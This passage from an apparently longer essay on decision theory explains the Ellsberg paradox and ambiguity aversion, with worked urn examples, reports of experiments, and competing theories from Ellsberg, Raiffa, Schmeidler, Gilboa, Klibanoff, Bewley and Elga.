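Ellsberg proved that anyone with the common preferences must violate either the complete ordering of acts or the sure-thing principle. The two-urn example doesn't show which, so he devised another that tests the sure-thing principle directly.

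### One urn with three colours

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. The four possible bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between the bets on red and on black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". They very often chose red first and "black or yellow" second. Both choices give a known chance of winning, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

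If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay $100. Under the sure-thing principle, people should therefore ignore the yellow balls when choosing within a pair. Without them, the second pair is the same as the first, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but the common choices break this rule.

These choices also fit no probabilities. If red, black and yellow have probabilities *r*, *b* and *y*, preferring red to black requires *r* > *b*, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*. An observer who knew that red had a probability of 1/3 would conclude from the first choice that the probability of black was less than 1/3, and from the second that it was more.

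The only events for which the observer can find no probability are those that include exactly one of black and yellow. The same person will surely prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on red, and further choices would reveal probabilities close to 2/3 and 1/3 for these two events.

A suspicious person might think the experimenter put in very few black balls to make the bet on black lose. But then there must be many yellow balls, and "red or yellow" is an excellent bet, so suspicion about a fixed urn can't justify both of the common choices. It could if the experimenter were able to change the balls after hearing each answer, because the two questions would then concern different urns, which could have different probabilities.

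### Whom Ellsberg asked

Ellsberg described imaginary bets to people and asked what they would do, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", as he put it. Most of them were faculty members who attended his seminars at Chicago, Harvard, Northwestern, Yale and RAND, according to *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015). Ellsberg gave no figures for their answers, only phrases such as "a very frequent pattern".

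Ellsberg named some of the people he asked. Gérard Debreu, Robert Schlaifer and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey violated them cheerfully. Howard Raiffa tended to violate them, but felt guilty and went back to analyse the problem further. Ellsberg violated them himself, and so did Savage. Ellsberg wrote that Savage stood by his choices "when last tested by me", and that he had been reluctant to try him again.

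This was a serious matter for Savage, because the sure-thing principle was his own. He had corrected his choices in Allais's example but seems not to have done so with the urns, although Ellsberg is the only source for this. Zappia finds no mention of Ellsberg in Savage's published work except in an annotated bibliography, which lists the 1961 papers as an important line of dissent. In a letter to de Finetti in March 1962, Savage conceded that there might be some truth in Ellsberg's argument but said he found it hard to clarify his own thoughts on it.

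A few seminars of theorists answering questions about imaginary money are weak evidence of how common these choices are. Ellsberg could also point to an almost identical experiment by his former teacher John Chipman, who used boxes of match heads and stems and paid small sums for correct bets. But Ellsberg's main claim needed much less evidence. Savage had defended his postulates by arguing that reasonable people who understood them would correct choices that violated them. A handful of experts who understood the postulates perfectly and still refused to change their choices were enough to show that this is not always true, provided they were sincere.

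### Ambiguity

Ellsberg wanted to know how these people were choosing, if not by probabilities. Those who made the common choices told him that they were responding to how much they knew about the chances in each bet. They were not simply comparing the best or worst results, because every bet could win $100 or nothing, and anyone who looked only at these extremes would have been indifferent.

Ellsberg called the relevant quality ambiguity. It depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of a person's information, and it determines how much confidence the person can have in any estimate of the chances. A small sample is one source of ambiguity. But people with plenty of information may also lack confidence, because they doubt that it is relevant or because experts disagree. Ellsberg expected ambiguity in the results of research and development, the performance of a new president,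 and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

Ellsberg returned to Shackle's cricket match to show the difference, using the example of an American who has never heard of cricket. He expected that this person would bet much as Savage recommends on a die roll to decide which side bats first. But he would not have been surprised if the same person broke the axioms when forced to bet heavily on England winning the match.

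People facing ambiguity still know something about the chances. At the three-colour urn, they know that the chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the chance of black is somewhere between 0 and 2/3. Ambiguity is also distinct from the reasons people have for thinking an event unlikely. Ellsberg assumed that people use everything they know, including guesses and rumours, to reach a best estimate of the chances, and can then ask how far to trust it. Any doubt that could be expressed as a change in the likelihoods should already be part of the estimate.

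### A rule for choosing under ambiguity

Ellsberg proposed a rule, based on one by the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, for people who care about both their best estimate and its reliability. They begin with all the assignments of probabilities that still seem reasonable, and pick one as the best estimate. For each act they calculate two expected utilities: *est*, using the best estimate, and *min*, the lowest that any of the reasonable assignments gives. They also judge their confidence in the best estimate, *ρ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then choose the act with the highest value of

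*ρ* × *est* + (1 − *ρ*) × *min*

For the three-colour urn, suppose that $100 is worth 6 units of utility and $0 is worth none, and that the best estimate gives each colour a probability of 1/3. The bet on black then has an expected utility of 2 on the best estimate, but 0 if the urn has no black balls. At a confidence of 1/4, its index is (1/4 × 2) + (3/4 × 0), or 0.5. Ellsberg's figures for all four bets are:

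| Bet | *est* | *min* | Index at confidence 1/4 | Index at confidence 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At either level of confidence, the rule ranks red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", which matches the common choices. The gap in each pair shrinks as confidence grows and disappears at a confidence of 1, where the rule is the same as maximising expected utility.

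An observer can't find a single probability for black because the apparent probability depends on whether black would make the person win or lose. At a confidence of 1/4, a person following the rule values the bet on black as if black had a probability of 1/12, since 1/12 of 6 is 0.5, but values "red or yellow" as if black had a probability of 7/12. In an abstract for RAND, Ellsberg stressed that such people do not expect the worst, although they act as if it were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply.

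The rule can also fit the two urns. Suppose that a win is worth 1 and every possible mixture in the unknown urn seems reasonable. A bet on red from that urn then has an index of *ρ*/2. A person who still prefers the known urn when it has 49 red balls must have a confidence below 0.98, so even slight doubt can explain this preference. If the person becomes indifferent when the known urn has 40 red balls, *ρ* is 0.8. But if only mixtures with 25 to 75 red balls seemed reasonable, indifference at the same point would imply a confidence of 0.6. An observer therefore can't calculate the person's confidence from this choice without knowing which mixtures the person considers reasonable.

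Ellsberg noticed that his rule tends to favour whatever people already do, "even perhaps at high risk", over innovations with ambiguous results. Suppose long records show that a factory's current process spoils 20 per cent of its batches. The engineers' best estimate for a new process is 10 per cent, but anything up to 40 per cent seems reasonable. At a confidence of 1/2, the rule treats the new process as if it spoiled 25 per cent, so the factory keeps the old one. Ellsberg said this tendency might recommend the rule to some people and discredit it with others. The rule also can't protect people from dangers they overlook in what they do every day, and Ellsberg warned that such oversights can make confidence in a familiar activity self-deceptive.

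### Is the worst case counted twice?

Ellsberg imagined an exasperated follower of Savage replying that a careful person's best estimate already gives the worst possibilities their proper weight, so considering the worst case again counts it twice. If the estimate contains everything the person knows, the follower would say, the person should use it and stop complaining about ignorance.

Ellsberg's cautious bettor answers that the estimate may contain everything he knows and still not be worth much. He would rely on it if he were betting pennies. When the stakes are high, he also wants to know how much he could reasonably expect to lose, and he will accept a slightly lower payoff, judged by his best estimate, for an act that does fairly well across the whole range. Ellsberg added that such a person's preferences are not circular, and that there was no obvious reason to think the rule would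 do worse in the long run.

The extra weight on the worst case would be double counting if it were meant to correct the estimate, but it isn't a mistake in arithmetic when it serves as a policy about how far to rely on the estimate. The claim about the long run is less secure. A person who faces a thousand unrelated ambiguous choices, and whose best estimates are right on average, will do worse in total by repeatedly giving up expected gains for safety. The cautious bettor can reply that he doesn't know whether his estimates are right on average. Knight's investor, who had no statistics, didn't know this either when he took on a hundred ventures.

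Ellsberg did not claim to have proved that the cautious bettor was right. He admitted that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had given him doubts about the reasons for the rule, but he found the arguments against it no more compelling.

### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa, who taught at Harvard, published a cleverer reply in the same issue of the journal. He observed that anyone who is free to choose the colour can remove the ambiguity with a coin. Toss it, bet on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads, and bet on black if it lands tails. If the urn contains *n* red balls, the chance of winning is

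½ × *n*/100 + ½ × (100 − *n*)/100 = ½

The *n* cancels out, leaving a 50 per cent chance. With 30 red balls, for example, the chance is half of 30 per cent plus half of 70 per cent, and with no red balls it is half of 0 plus half of 100. The unknown urn therefore gives the same even chance as the known one, and there is no reason to pay more for the known urn. A person who prefers to bet on red from a known urn with 49 red balls is accepting a 49 per cent chance when tossing a coin to choose a colour in the unknown urn would give 50 per cent, whatever that urn contains.

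Ellsberg had partly anticipated this in a footnote. His questions never let people choose both the colour and the urn, and he agreed that tossing a coin might affect their choices if they could. Someone who has to bet on red can't toss a coin to choose between red and black. Raiffa's method therefore doesn't make the answers to the original questions fit a probability.

It also doesn't conflict with Ellsberg's rule. If we apply the rule to the whole plan of tossing the coin and then betting, the expectation is 1/2 both on the best estimate and in the worst case. The index is then 1/2 at any level of confidence, so a follower of the rule will choose the coin over the known urn with 49 red balls.

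After the toss, however, the bettor may want to abandon the plan. Suppose the coin lands heads and the bettor's confidence is 1/2. The bettor now holds an ordinary bet on red from the unknown urn, with an index of only 1/4, and would rather have a bet on red from the known urn with 49 red balls. To benefit from the coin, the bettor must stick to the plan. Savage's followers don't need this self-command, because they learn nothing about the urn from the toss and so have no reason to change their minds. A supporter of Raiffa can add that someone could draw the ball first and keep it hidden while the bettor tosses the coin. Whatever the ball's colour, the coin will match it half the time, and it would be odd for the order of events to matter so much.

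Raiffa also used a coin to argue that the common choices in the three-colour problem are inconsistent. Suppose you prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Then consider two plans:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | bet on red | bet on "black or yellow" |
| B | bet on black | bet on "red or yellow" |

Each plan gives an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball. If the ball is red, plan A wins on heads and plan B on tails. If it is black, plan A wins on tails and plan B on heads. If it is yellow, both win on tails. Neither plan is better, then, even though plan A seems the one you should prefer because it gives you the bet you prefer whichever way the coin lands.

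Ellsberg later answered that the coin changed the problem he had posed, or else that the preference Raiffa found compelling was not compelling. The second answer is quite persuasive. A person who dislikes ambiguity objects to the bet on black because the urn may contain few black balls, and to the bet on "red or yellow" because it may contain many. Plan B combines the two bets, and the ambiguity cancels because whatever makes one worse makes the other better. A person can therefore consistently dislike each bet alone and accept the combination. Raiffa's step from the separate bets to the plans assumes that this cannot happen, which is very close to assuming the sure-thing principle.

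In practical decisions, tossing a coin often doesn't help. The merchant of 1937 can pay £1,000 to move his goods or risk losing £10,000 in a war. If he tosses a coin to decide, his average loss is £5,500 if war comes and £500 if it doesn't, so the result still depends on the unknown chance of war. Moving the goods costs £1,000 either way. Raiffa's method removed the ambiguity completely because the bets on red and black were mirror images with the same prize, and few practical decisions have that symmetry.

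### What the thesis took from Keynes

Zappia points out that Ellsberg's 1961 article discusses Knight but never mentions Keynes. While writing his thesis, Ellsberg read the *Treatise on Probability* and, according to Moscati and Zappia, realised that Keynes had already raised his question. The thesis and the article overlap by less than a tenth. Ellsberg did not publish the thesis until 2001, so for almost forty years few economists knew about the connection to Keynes.

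Ellsberg took two main ideas from Keynes. One was the weight of argument, which he thought "closely related" to his own notion of ambiguity. Keynes held that any new relevant evidence adds weight, but in Ellsberg's account new evidence may increase ambiguity if it contradicts the evidence people already have. A conflicting report can therefore add weight to a person's argument while leaving them less confident in its conclusion.

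The other idea was that some beliefs can't be compared. According to Zappia, Ellsberg credited Keynes with introducing this formally, and connected the walker with the black clouds and high barometer to his own experience as a military analyst. He described a panel of intelligence experts advising the president on the Soviet arsenal. Although each expert gives precise probabilities, no two give the same ones, so the president is in the walker's position.

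Keynes had offered little mathematics for such beliefs. Ellsberg found more in the theories of imprecise probability developed by Bernard Koopman, Irving Good and Cedric Smith. If one event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 and another between 0.4 and 0.6, it may be impossible to say which is more likely. Ellsberg used Smith's work to show that such beliefs need not expose a person to a Dutch book. He thought de Finetti's assumption that people will take either side of a bet at the same price was "fairly gratuitous".

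Ellsberg did not think that vague beliefs have to leave people undecided. In the thesis he extended his rule to include the best reasonable expectation, *max*, as well as the worst:

*ρ* × *est* + (1 − *ρ*) × [*α* × *max* + (1 − *α*) × *min*]

Here *α* measures how much attention the person gives to the hopeful possibilities. If *α* is 0, this is the rule of 1961. With a confidence of 1/4 and an *α* of 3/4, the bet on black has an index of 2.75 against 2 for red, and "red or yellow" has 4.75 against 4 for "black or yellow", so the person prefers the ambiguous bet in both cases. The minority who seek out ambiguity choose this way, which the earlier rule couldn't explain. Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable than the majority. But a rule with two adjustable numbers can fit many different patterns of choice, and Ellsberg did not say how to set either number.

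Zappia notes that Ellsberg overlooked Keynes's criticism of maximising expectations, and apparently did not know how Keynes had used a pair of urns. Keynes's tentative 1921 formula gave the urn with known contents the higher value whichever colour wins, so anyone following it would have made the common choices.

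## Experiments and theories after Ellsberg

After Ellsberg's seminars, other researchers put similar questions to students, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives. Machina and Siniscalchi, who survey these experiments, report widespread ambiguity aversion, meaning a preference for bets with known chances. In 1964 Selwyn Becker and Fred Brownson found that people would pay extra to draw from an urn whose contents they knew. Their subjects also liked an urn with unknown contents less when the range of possible mixtures was wider, though some later experimenters found no such effect.

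In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the number of red balls in the three-colour urn. If the urn held no red balls, anyone would bet on black rather than red, and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow", and if it held only red balls, anyone would do the opposite. Both patterns obey the sure-thing principle. As the number of red balls rises, someone who dislikes ambiguity will switch to red before "red or yellow", and will break the principle in between. They tried seven urns of 100 balls, with between 20 and 50 red, and found the most violations when 33 were red, almost exactly Ellsberg's proportion.

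In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used problems taken from Allais and Ellsberg to test Savage's expectation that reasonable people would correct choices that broke his sure-thing principle. They showed each subject an argument for the option they had rejected, then asked them to choose again. With Allais's gambles, choices that broke the principle were still the most common. Reading one argument falls short of thorough reflection, but the result does not support Savage's expectation.

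### Pricing one bet or two

Tversky later doubted that people dislike ambiguity itself. He and Chip Heath found that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about a subject are willing to bet on it even when the chances are unknown. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, proposed that people avoid an ambiguous bet mainly when they compare it with something they know more about.

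In one of their studies, 141 Stanford undergraduates said how much they would pay for a ticket worth $100 if a chip of a certain colour came out of a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held 100 in an unknown proportion. Some students priced a ticket for only one of the bags, while others priced both. Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, give the average prices:

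| | Known bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| Students who priced one ticket | $17.94 | $18.42 |
| Students who priced both | $24.34 | $14.85 |

The students who saw only the unknown bag valued it as highly as others valued the known one. If that result is general, the same people would seem to have quite different attitudes depending on how the experimenter presented the bets.

The gap in price may not always disappear when people value the bets separately. Chow and Sarin found in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001) that it shrank but did not disappear. Arlo-Costa and Helzner found a large gap among 97 students at Carnegie Mellon, who could win $55. Two groups priced a bet on the known bag first, and offered an average of $15.33 and $13.65. Two other groups priced a bet on the unknown bag first, and offered an average of $5.42 and $6.40. The experimenters assigned whole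 classes to each group, so differences between classes could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Fox and Tversky acknowledged that someone who sees only the unknown bag might think of a 50–50 bag unprompted. That is plausible, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute, because an experimenter can't check what comparisons a subject makes silently.

### Is it bad arithmetic?

People might also avoid the unknown urn because they are bad at combining chances. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns, each containing ten red or black balls:

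- Urn 1 has five balls of each colour.
- Urn 2 has an unknown mixture.
- Urn 3 has between zero and ten red balls, and a draw from eleven numbered tickets decides how many.
- Urn 4 has ten red balls or ten black ones, and a draw from two tickets decides which.

The subjects chose a colour for each urn and stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer then generated a random offer, and bought the bet at that offer if it was above the stated price. This gives people a reason to be honest, since a price that is too high may lose them a good offer and one that is too low may make them sell too cheaply. At the University of British Columbia, 104 people played for 2 Canadian dollars an urn, and 38 students played for 20. Their average prices were:

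| | Urn 1 | Urn 2 | Urn 3 | Urn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 prize | $1.06 | $0.88 | $0.93 | $0.95 |
| $20 prize | $8.37 | $6.66 | $7.25 | $7.74 |

The chance of winning is 1/2 for urns 1, 3 and 4, so anyone who combines the two stages correctly and cares only about the overall chance should price them equally. Only 23 of the 142 subjects did so, and 22 of them also gave the unknown urn the same price. Of the other 119, only six priced the unknown urn the same as urn 1.

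Seventeen of the 22 priced every bet at half the prize, and Halevy acknowledges that they may just have picked a round number. The result therefore doesn't establish that ambiguity aversion is a mistake that numerate people avoid. The association was weaker without those 17, but it was still there.

Later experiments count against the harsh conclusion. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, almost a quarter of the people who combined the stages correctly were still not neutral about ambiguity, and all of them were among the more quantitatively skilled subjects. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) tested policy makers as well as students. Most of them combined simple stated probabilities correctly, and their choices were much more strongly linked to their attitudes to ambiguity when the second layer of uncertainty had no stated probabilities. Some people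 avoid the unknown urn because two-stage chances confuse them, but others avoid it even though they can do the arithmetic.

### When people seek ambiguity

In his thesis, Ellsberg also imagined an urn with ten balls of each of ten colours, and another with 100 balls of those colours in unknown numbers. If you win unless the ball is red, the first urn gives you a 90 per cent chance, and he expected most people to prefer it. If you win only if the ball is red, the first urn gives you a 10 per cent chance. He thought a significant number of people would choose the unknown urn for this bet, because the chance there might be much higher.

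Experiments have largely borne him out, and losses tend to reverse the pattern. When a loss is unlikely, people fear that its true chance is higher than they think. When it is likely, they hope that the chance is lower. The usual tendencies are:

| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | avoid ambiguity | often seek it |
| Loss | often seek it | avoid ambiguity |

According to Machina and Siniscalchi, actuaries and insurance underwriters also avoid ambiguity when they consider unlikely losses. This helps explain why an insurer might charge more for a new kind of risk than for an old one with the same estimated chance of loss.

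The table simplifies the evidence. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann tested more than 500 people and found the usual aversion for moderately likely gains. Their subjects were neutral or sought ambiguity when they faced losses or lower likelihoods. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) found that a large majority of subjects were neutral even about gains when they could choose which event to bet on. Choosing the colour removes any fear that the experimenter has filled the urn with the other colour. But this can't fully explain the neutrality, because Halevy's subjects also chose their colours and only 28 of the 142 gave urns 1 and 2 the same price.

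Trautmann and van de Kuilen reviewed the field in *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015) and found mixed results on what strengthens or weakens these attitudes, which psychological mechanisms produce them, and how they relate to behaviour outside the laboratory. The attitudes do seem to depend on the person as well as the experiment. Across six waves of a survey of a broad population sample, they varied between people but were stable over time, and were similar for questions about financial markets and climate change.

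Many sensible people break Savage's postulates, but no attitude to ambiguity is universal. A theory that allowed only for ambiguity aversion would misdescribe a large minority of people, and perhaps a majority when gains are unlikely.

### Theories that allow these choices

Ellsberg's rule fitted the common choices, but he did not derive it from axioms as Savage had derived expected utility. In 1989 David Schmeidler, an Israeli economist, published a theory derived from axioms. He replaced probabilities with weights that need not add up as probabilities do. For the 90-ball urn, a person might give red a weight of 1/3, black 1/6 and yellow 1/6, but give "black or yellow" 2/3. The separate weights of black and yellow add up to only 1/3, half their joint weight. If "red or yellow" has a weight of 1/2, the person makes the common choices, preferring red to black (1/3 against 1/6) and "black or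 yellow" to "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/2).

Such weights are harder to use when a bet has several prizes. Suppose each colour has a weight of 1/2, and a bet pays £7 for red, £8 for black and £9 for yellow. Multiplying each prize by its weight and adding the results gives £12, although the bet can't pay more than £9. Schmeidler's method starts with £7, since the bet always pays at least that much. It then adds £1 times the weight of "black or yellow", since either colour pays at least £8, and another £1 times the weight of yellow, which pays £9. No weight is greater than 1, so the total can't exceed £9.

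In the same year, Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler published a theory based on sets of probabilities. In their theory, a person works out each act's lowest expected utility across the probabilities in the set, then chooses the act whose lowest value is highest. Ellsberg's rule is a special case in which the set shrinks towards the best estimate as confidence grows.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms use Raiffa's coin. They require that if a person finds two acts equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. Suppose any mixture of the 60 black and yellow balls is possible. In the worst case, a bet on black has no chance of winning, and the same is true of a bet on yellow. If a coin decides which of the two colours to bet on, the chance of winning is half of 2/3, or 1/3, whatever the mixture. Raiffa had used his coin to argue that disliking ambiguity was inconsistent,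 but Gilboa and Schmeidler took the preference for such a toss as part of what it means to dislike ambiguity.

Considering only the worst case can seem extreme. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a smoother alternative. In their theory, a person gives a probability to each possible mixture and calculates a bet's expected utility for each one. Before averaging these figures, the person adjusts them with a curve that makes low values count for more, just as ordinary risk aversion makes losses of money count for more than gains. The curve lets the theory avoid Woodbury's objection that probabilities of probabilities reduce to a single number. If the curve is a straight line, they do reduce, and the person chooses as Savage recommends.

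For example, suppose a win is worth 1, and a person thinks it equally likely that the 60 other balls are all black or all yellow. If the curve is the square root, a bet on red is worth √(1/3), or 0.58, and a bet on black is worth ½√(2/3) + ½√0, or 0.41. The table compares the results for all four bets with those from the worst-case rule, first when any mixture is possible and then when the person is sure that there are at least 20 balls of each colour.

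| Bet | Worst case, any mixture | Worst case, at least 20 of each | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Black | 0 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Red or yellow | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Black or yellow | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The last column uses a different scale, so numbers can be compared only within a column. All three columns match the choices people commonly make. But when any mixture is possible, a bet on "red or yellow" is worth no more under the worst-case rule than a bet on red alone, even though it also pays if the ball is yellow. With a narrower set of possible mixtures, the bet on "red or yellow" is worth more.

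Truman Bewley, an American economist, gave up completeness instead, as Savage had considered doing. In his theory, a person prefers one act to another only if it has a higher expected utility for every probability in the set. A bet on red is better than a bet on black if there are fewer than 30 black balls and worse if there are more, so the person can't rank the two. Bewley added that people keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative. Someone holding a ticket on black would therefore refuse to exchange it for a ticket on red.

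The choice can therefore depend on the starting point, even when the evidence and the stakes are the same. Suppose the merchant of 1937 thinks the probability of war is somewhere between 1/20 and 3/10. Moving his goods for £1,000 is worthwhile only if the probability of war is at least 1/10, so under Bewley's rule he leaves them in the port. If his standing arrangement were to ship them to safety at the same price, he would continue to do so.

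None of the theories fits all the choices people make. In an experiment by Yang and Yao, which Machina and Siniscalchi describe, subjects drew twice from an urn, replacing the ball after the first draw. A different colour won each time, for example red on the first draw and black on the second. If all the balls are the same colour, the subject wins exactly once. If half are red and half black, the subject has a 1/4 chance of winning nothing, a 1/2 chance of winning once and a 1/4 chance of winning twice. Every mixture gives an average of one win, and an even mixture gives the most variable result. Someone who dislikes risk therefore has no reason to prefer an urn with a known even mixture to one with an unknown mixture. Yet Yang and Yao found a substantial number of choices that violated the main theories. Perhaps some people avoid an unknown urn without working out how the mixture would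 affect their chances.

### Why investors run for safety

Economists have used the worst-case rule to explain why investors rush into cash and government bonds during a crisis. Suppose a company's bond will pay £100 if the company survives and £50 if it defaults. Investors think the chance of default is about 20 per cent and consider anything from 15 to 25 per cent reasonable. In the worst case, 25 per cent, the bond's expected payment is £87.50. Then something unfamiliar happens, such as the failure of a new kind of security, and the range widens to between 0 and 40 per cent. The central estimate is still 20 per cent, which makes the expected payment £90, but the worst case has fallen to £80. Investors who follow the rule, and are otherwise indifferent to risk, will now sell for any price above £80.

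Here a loss of confidence creates the kind of premium for cash that Keynes connected with weight, even if the central estimate stays the same.

In *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode* (2008), Ricardo Caballero and Arvind Krishnamurthy explained why this caution can be wasteful. Each bank fears that it will need cash late in the crisis, when there is none left, so each one hoards. But the banks can't all be last, so together they prepare for something that can't happen. If a central bank promises to lend if the crisis gets that bad, which it can do without knowing which bank will be last, the banks can release some of their cash now.

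Bewley's rule instead predicts that, with a range of 0 to 40 per cent, owners of the bond will not sell it for less than £100 and others will not pay more than £80. Trading stops, but nobody rushes to sell. Real crises have included both falling prices and markets in which hardly anyone traded, so each rule may describe some investors.

The evidence from individual investors is less clear than the models imply. Fair Observer's *How Ambiguity Aversion Affects Investment Choices* quotes researchers who found the usual pattern, in which people avoid ambiguity when gains are likely but seek it when gains are unlikely or when they face losses. But ambiguity aversion did not significantly affect whether people held the assets in the study. In the population sample questioned over six waves, however, people's attitudes to ambiguity predicted how much they put into risky assets. Prices alone can't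 show whether investors are averse to ambiguity, because investors whose single probability of default rose from 20 to 40 per cent would also value the bond at £80.

### Plans that people do not keep

A theory of ambiguity aversion can describe people's choices well and still be a bad guide to making them. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that anyone who accepts the common choices in Ellsberg's problems as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as refusing free information.

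Machina and Siniscalchi give an example of the problem. Someone has drawn a ball from the 90-ball urn and hidden it. A woman who follows the worst-case rule can take a ticket with a known 50% chance of winning $100, or she can continue. If she continues, she learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins $100. If it isn't, she bets on red or black for the same prize.

Before she learns anything, her best plan is to continue and then bet on black. This wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. Continuing and then betting on red has a worst-case chance of 1/3, and the ticket has a 1/2 chance of winning. But suppose she continues and learns that the ball is not yellow. The chance of red is now between 1/3 (if there are 60 black balls) and 1 (if there are none), and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so she abandons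 her plan and bets on red. If she foresees this at the start, continuing gives her a worst-case chance of only 1/3, so she takes the ticket even though a plan with a 2/3 chance was available.

In a variant without the ticket, she chooses whether to hear about yellow before she bets. If she bets on black without hearing, she wins with probability 2/3. If she hears first, she will switch to red, which, before hearing, she values at 1/3. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she would therefore pay up to $33 not to be told. Someone who maximises expected utility with a single probability never pays to avoid information in such a case, because at worst the information makes no difference to the choice.

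Marciano Siniscalchi has answered that it is not absurd for a person to know that she will change her mind and to plan around it. She avoids the information because she would act on it in a way she now disapproves of, much as someone on a diet might avoid keeping cake in the house. She doesn't have to think the information is misleading. This makes her behaviour understandable, but she still ends up with a worse chance than her own best plan offered.

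Eran Hanany and Klibanoff would have her stick to black. They let her consider the $100 she would have won if the ball had been yellow. If yellow would have paid nothing, she would choose red. This keeps her plans consistent, but it makes her choice depend on a prize she can no longer win. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complained of this kind of sensitivity to sunk costs. Machina and Siniscalchi also find it at odds with the usual idea that ambiguity concerns a person's information rather than the prizes.

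Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the set of probabilities so that no conflict can arise in the decision at hand. This does no harm in some decisions, for example if the woman only learns the result of a separate coin toss, but it does a great deal of harm in this one. The set must allow any reasonable probability that the ball is not yellow to be combined with any reasonable probability that it is red once yellow is excluded. Both range from 1/3 to 1, so the probability of red, which is their product, ranges from 1/9 to 1. The woman would have to accept this whole range, although she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

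Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought Ellsberg's choices were better explained as a sensible habit misapplied. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet can often manipulate the odds, so it makes sense to be wary of bets one doesn't understand, and people carry this habit into the laboratory. This reasonably explains a student's first reaction to an urn, but it doesn't easily explain Savage, who understood the problem and, according to Ellsberg, kept his choices.

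Their argument shows that the common choices can leave a person worse off when decisions come in sequence, but not that the woman should have had a single probability of black from the start, since nothing she knows about the urn gives her one. Like the hesitant merchant, she could settle on one only for the sake of consistency.

### Elga's two bets

Philosophers have had a similar argument about belief, and many hold that scanty evidence can justify an imprecise probability, an idea some trace to the intervals in Keynes's *Treatise*. They often picture a person's belief as a committee whose members each have an exact probability. The person believes that one event is more likely than another only if every member agrees, and the members each revise their own probabilities when new evidence arrives. New evidence can make a belief less precise. In the last example, the probability of red was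 exactly 1/3 until the woman learned that the ball was not yellow, after which it ranged from 1/3 to 1.

The American philosopher Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), imagined a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? It seems silly to answer 0.54, and a defender of imprecise probability would say that the evidence justifies only a range, for example from 0.1 to 0.8. Elga argued that a person with such a range has no good way to decide about the following two bets, offered one straight after the other:

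| | Toothpaste | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing between them, and cares only about the money. Accepting both bets guarantees $5, so Elga thought it clearly irrational to reject both.

Someone who assigns an exact probability *p* to toothpaste will never reject both bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is positive if *p* is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive if *p* is above 0.4. Every value of *p* satisfies at least one of these conditions. But if the probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. The committee members disagree about each bet, so a rule that allows anything some member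 recommends permits rejecting A and then rejecting B. The worst-case rule, applied to one bet at a time, requires rejecting both, and so does Bewley's rule if the person starts with no bets.

The obvious answer is to judge the two offers as a package. Every member of the committee ranks accepting both above rejecting both, and accepting both also satisfies the worst-case rule. Elga replies by considering a person who has already turned down bet A and now has only to decide whether to accept bet B. Another person with the same beliefs, who was never offered bet A, faces the same possible gains and losses. If the second person may refuse bet B, it is hard to see why the first may not, since neither can get bet A any more.

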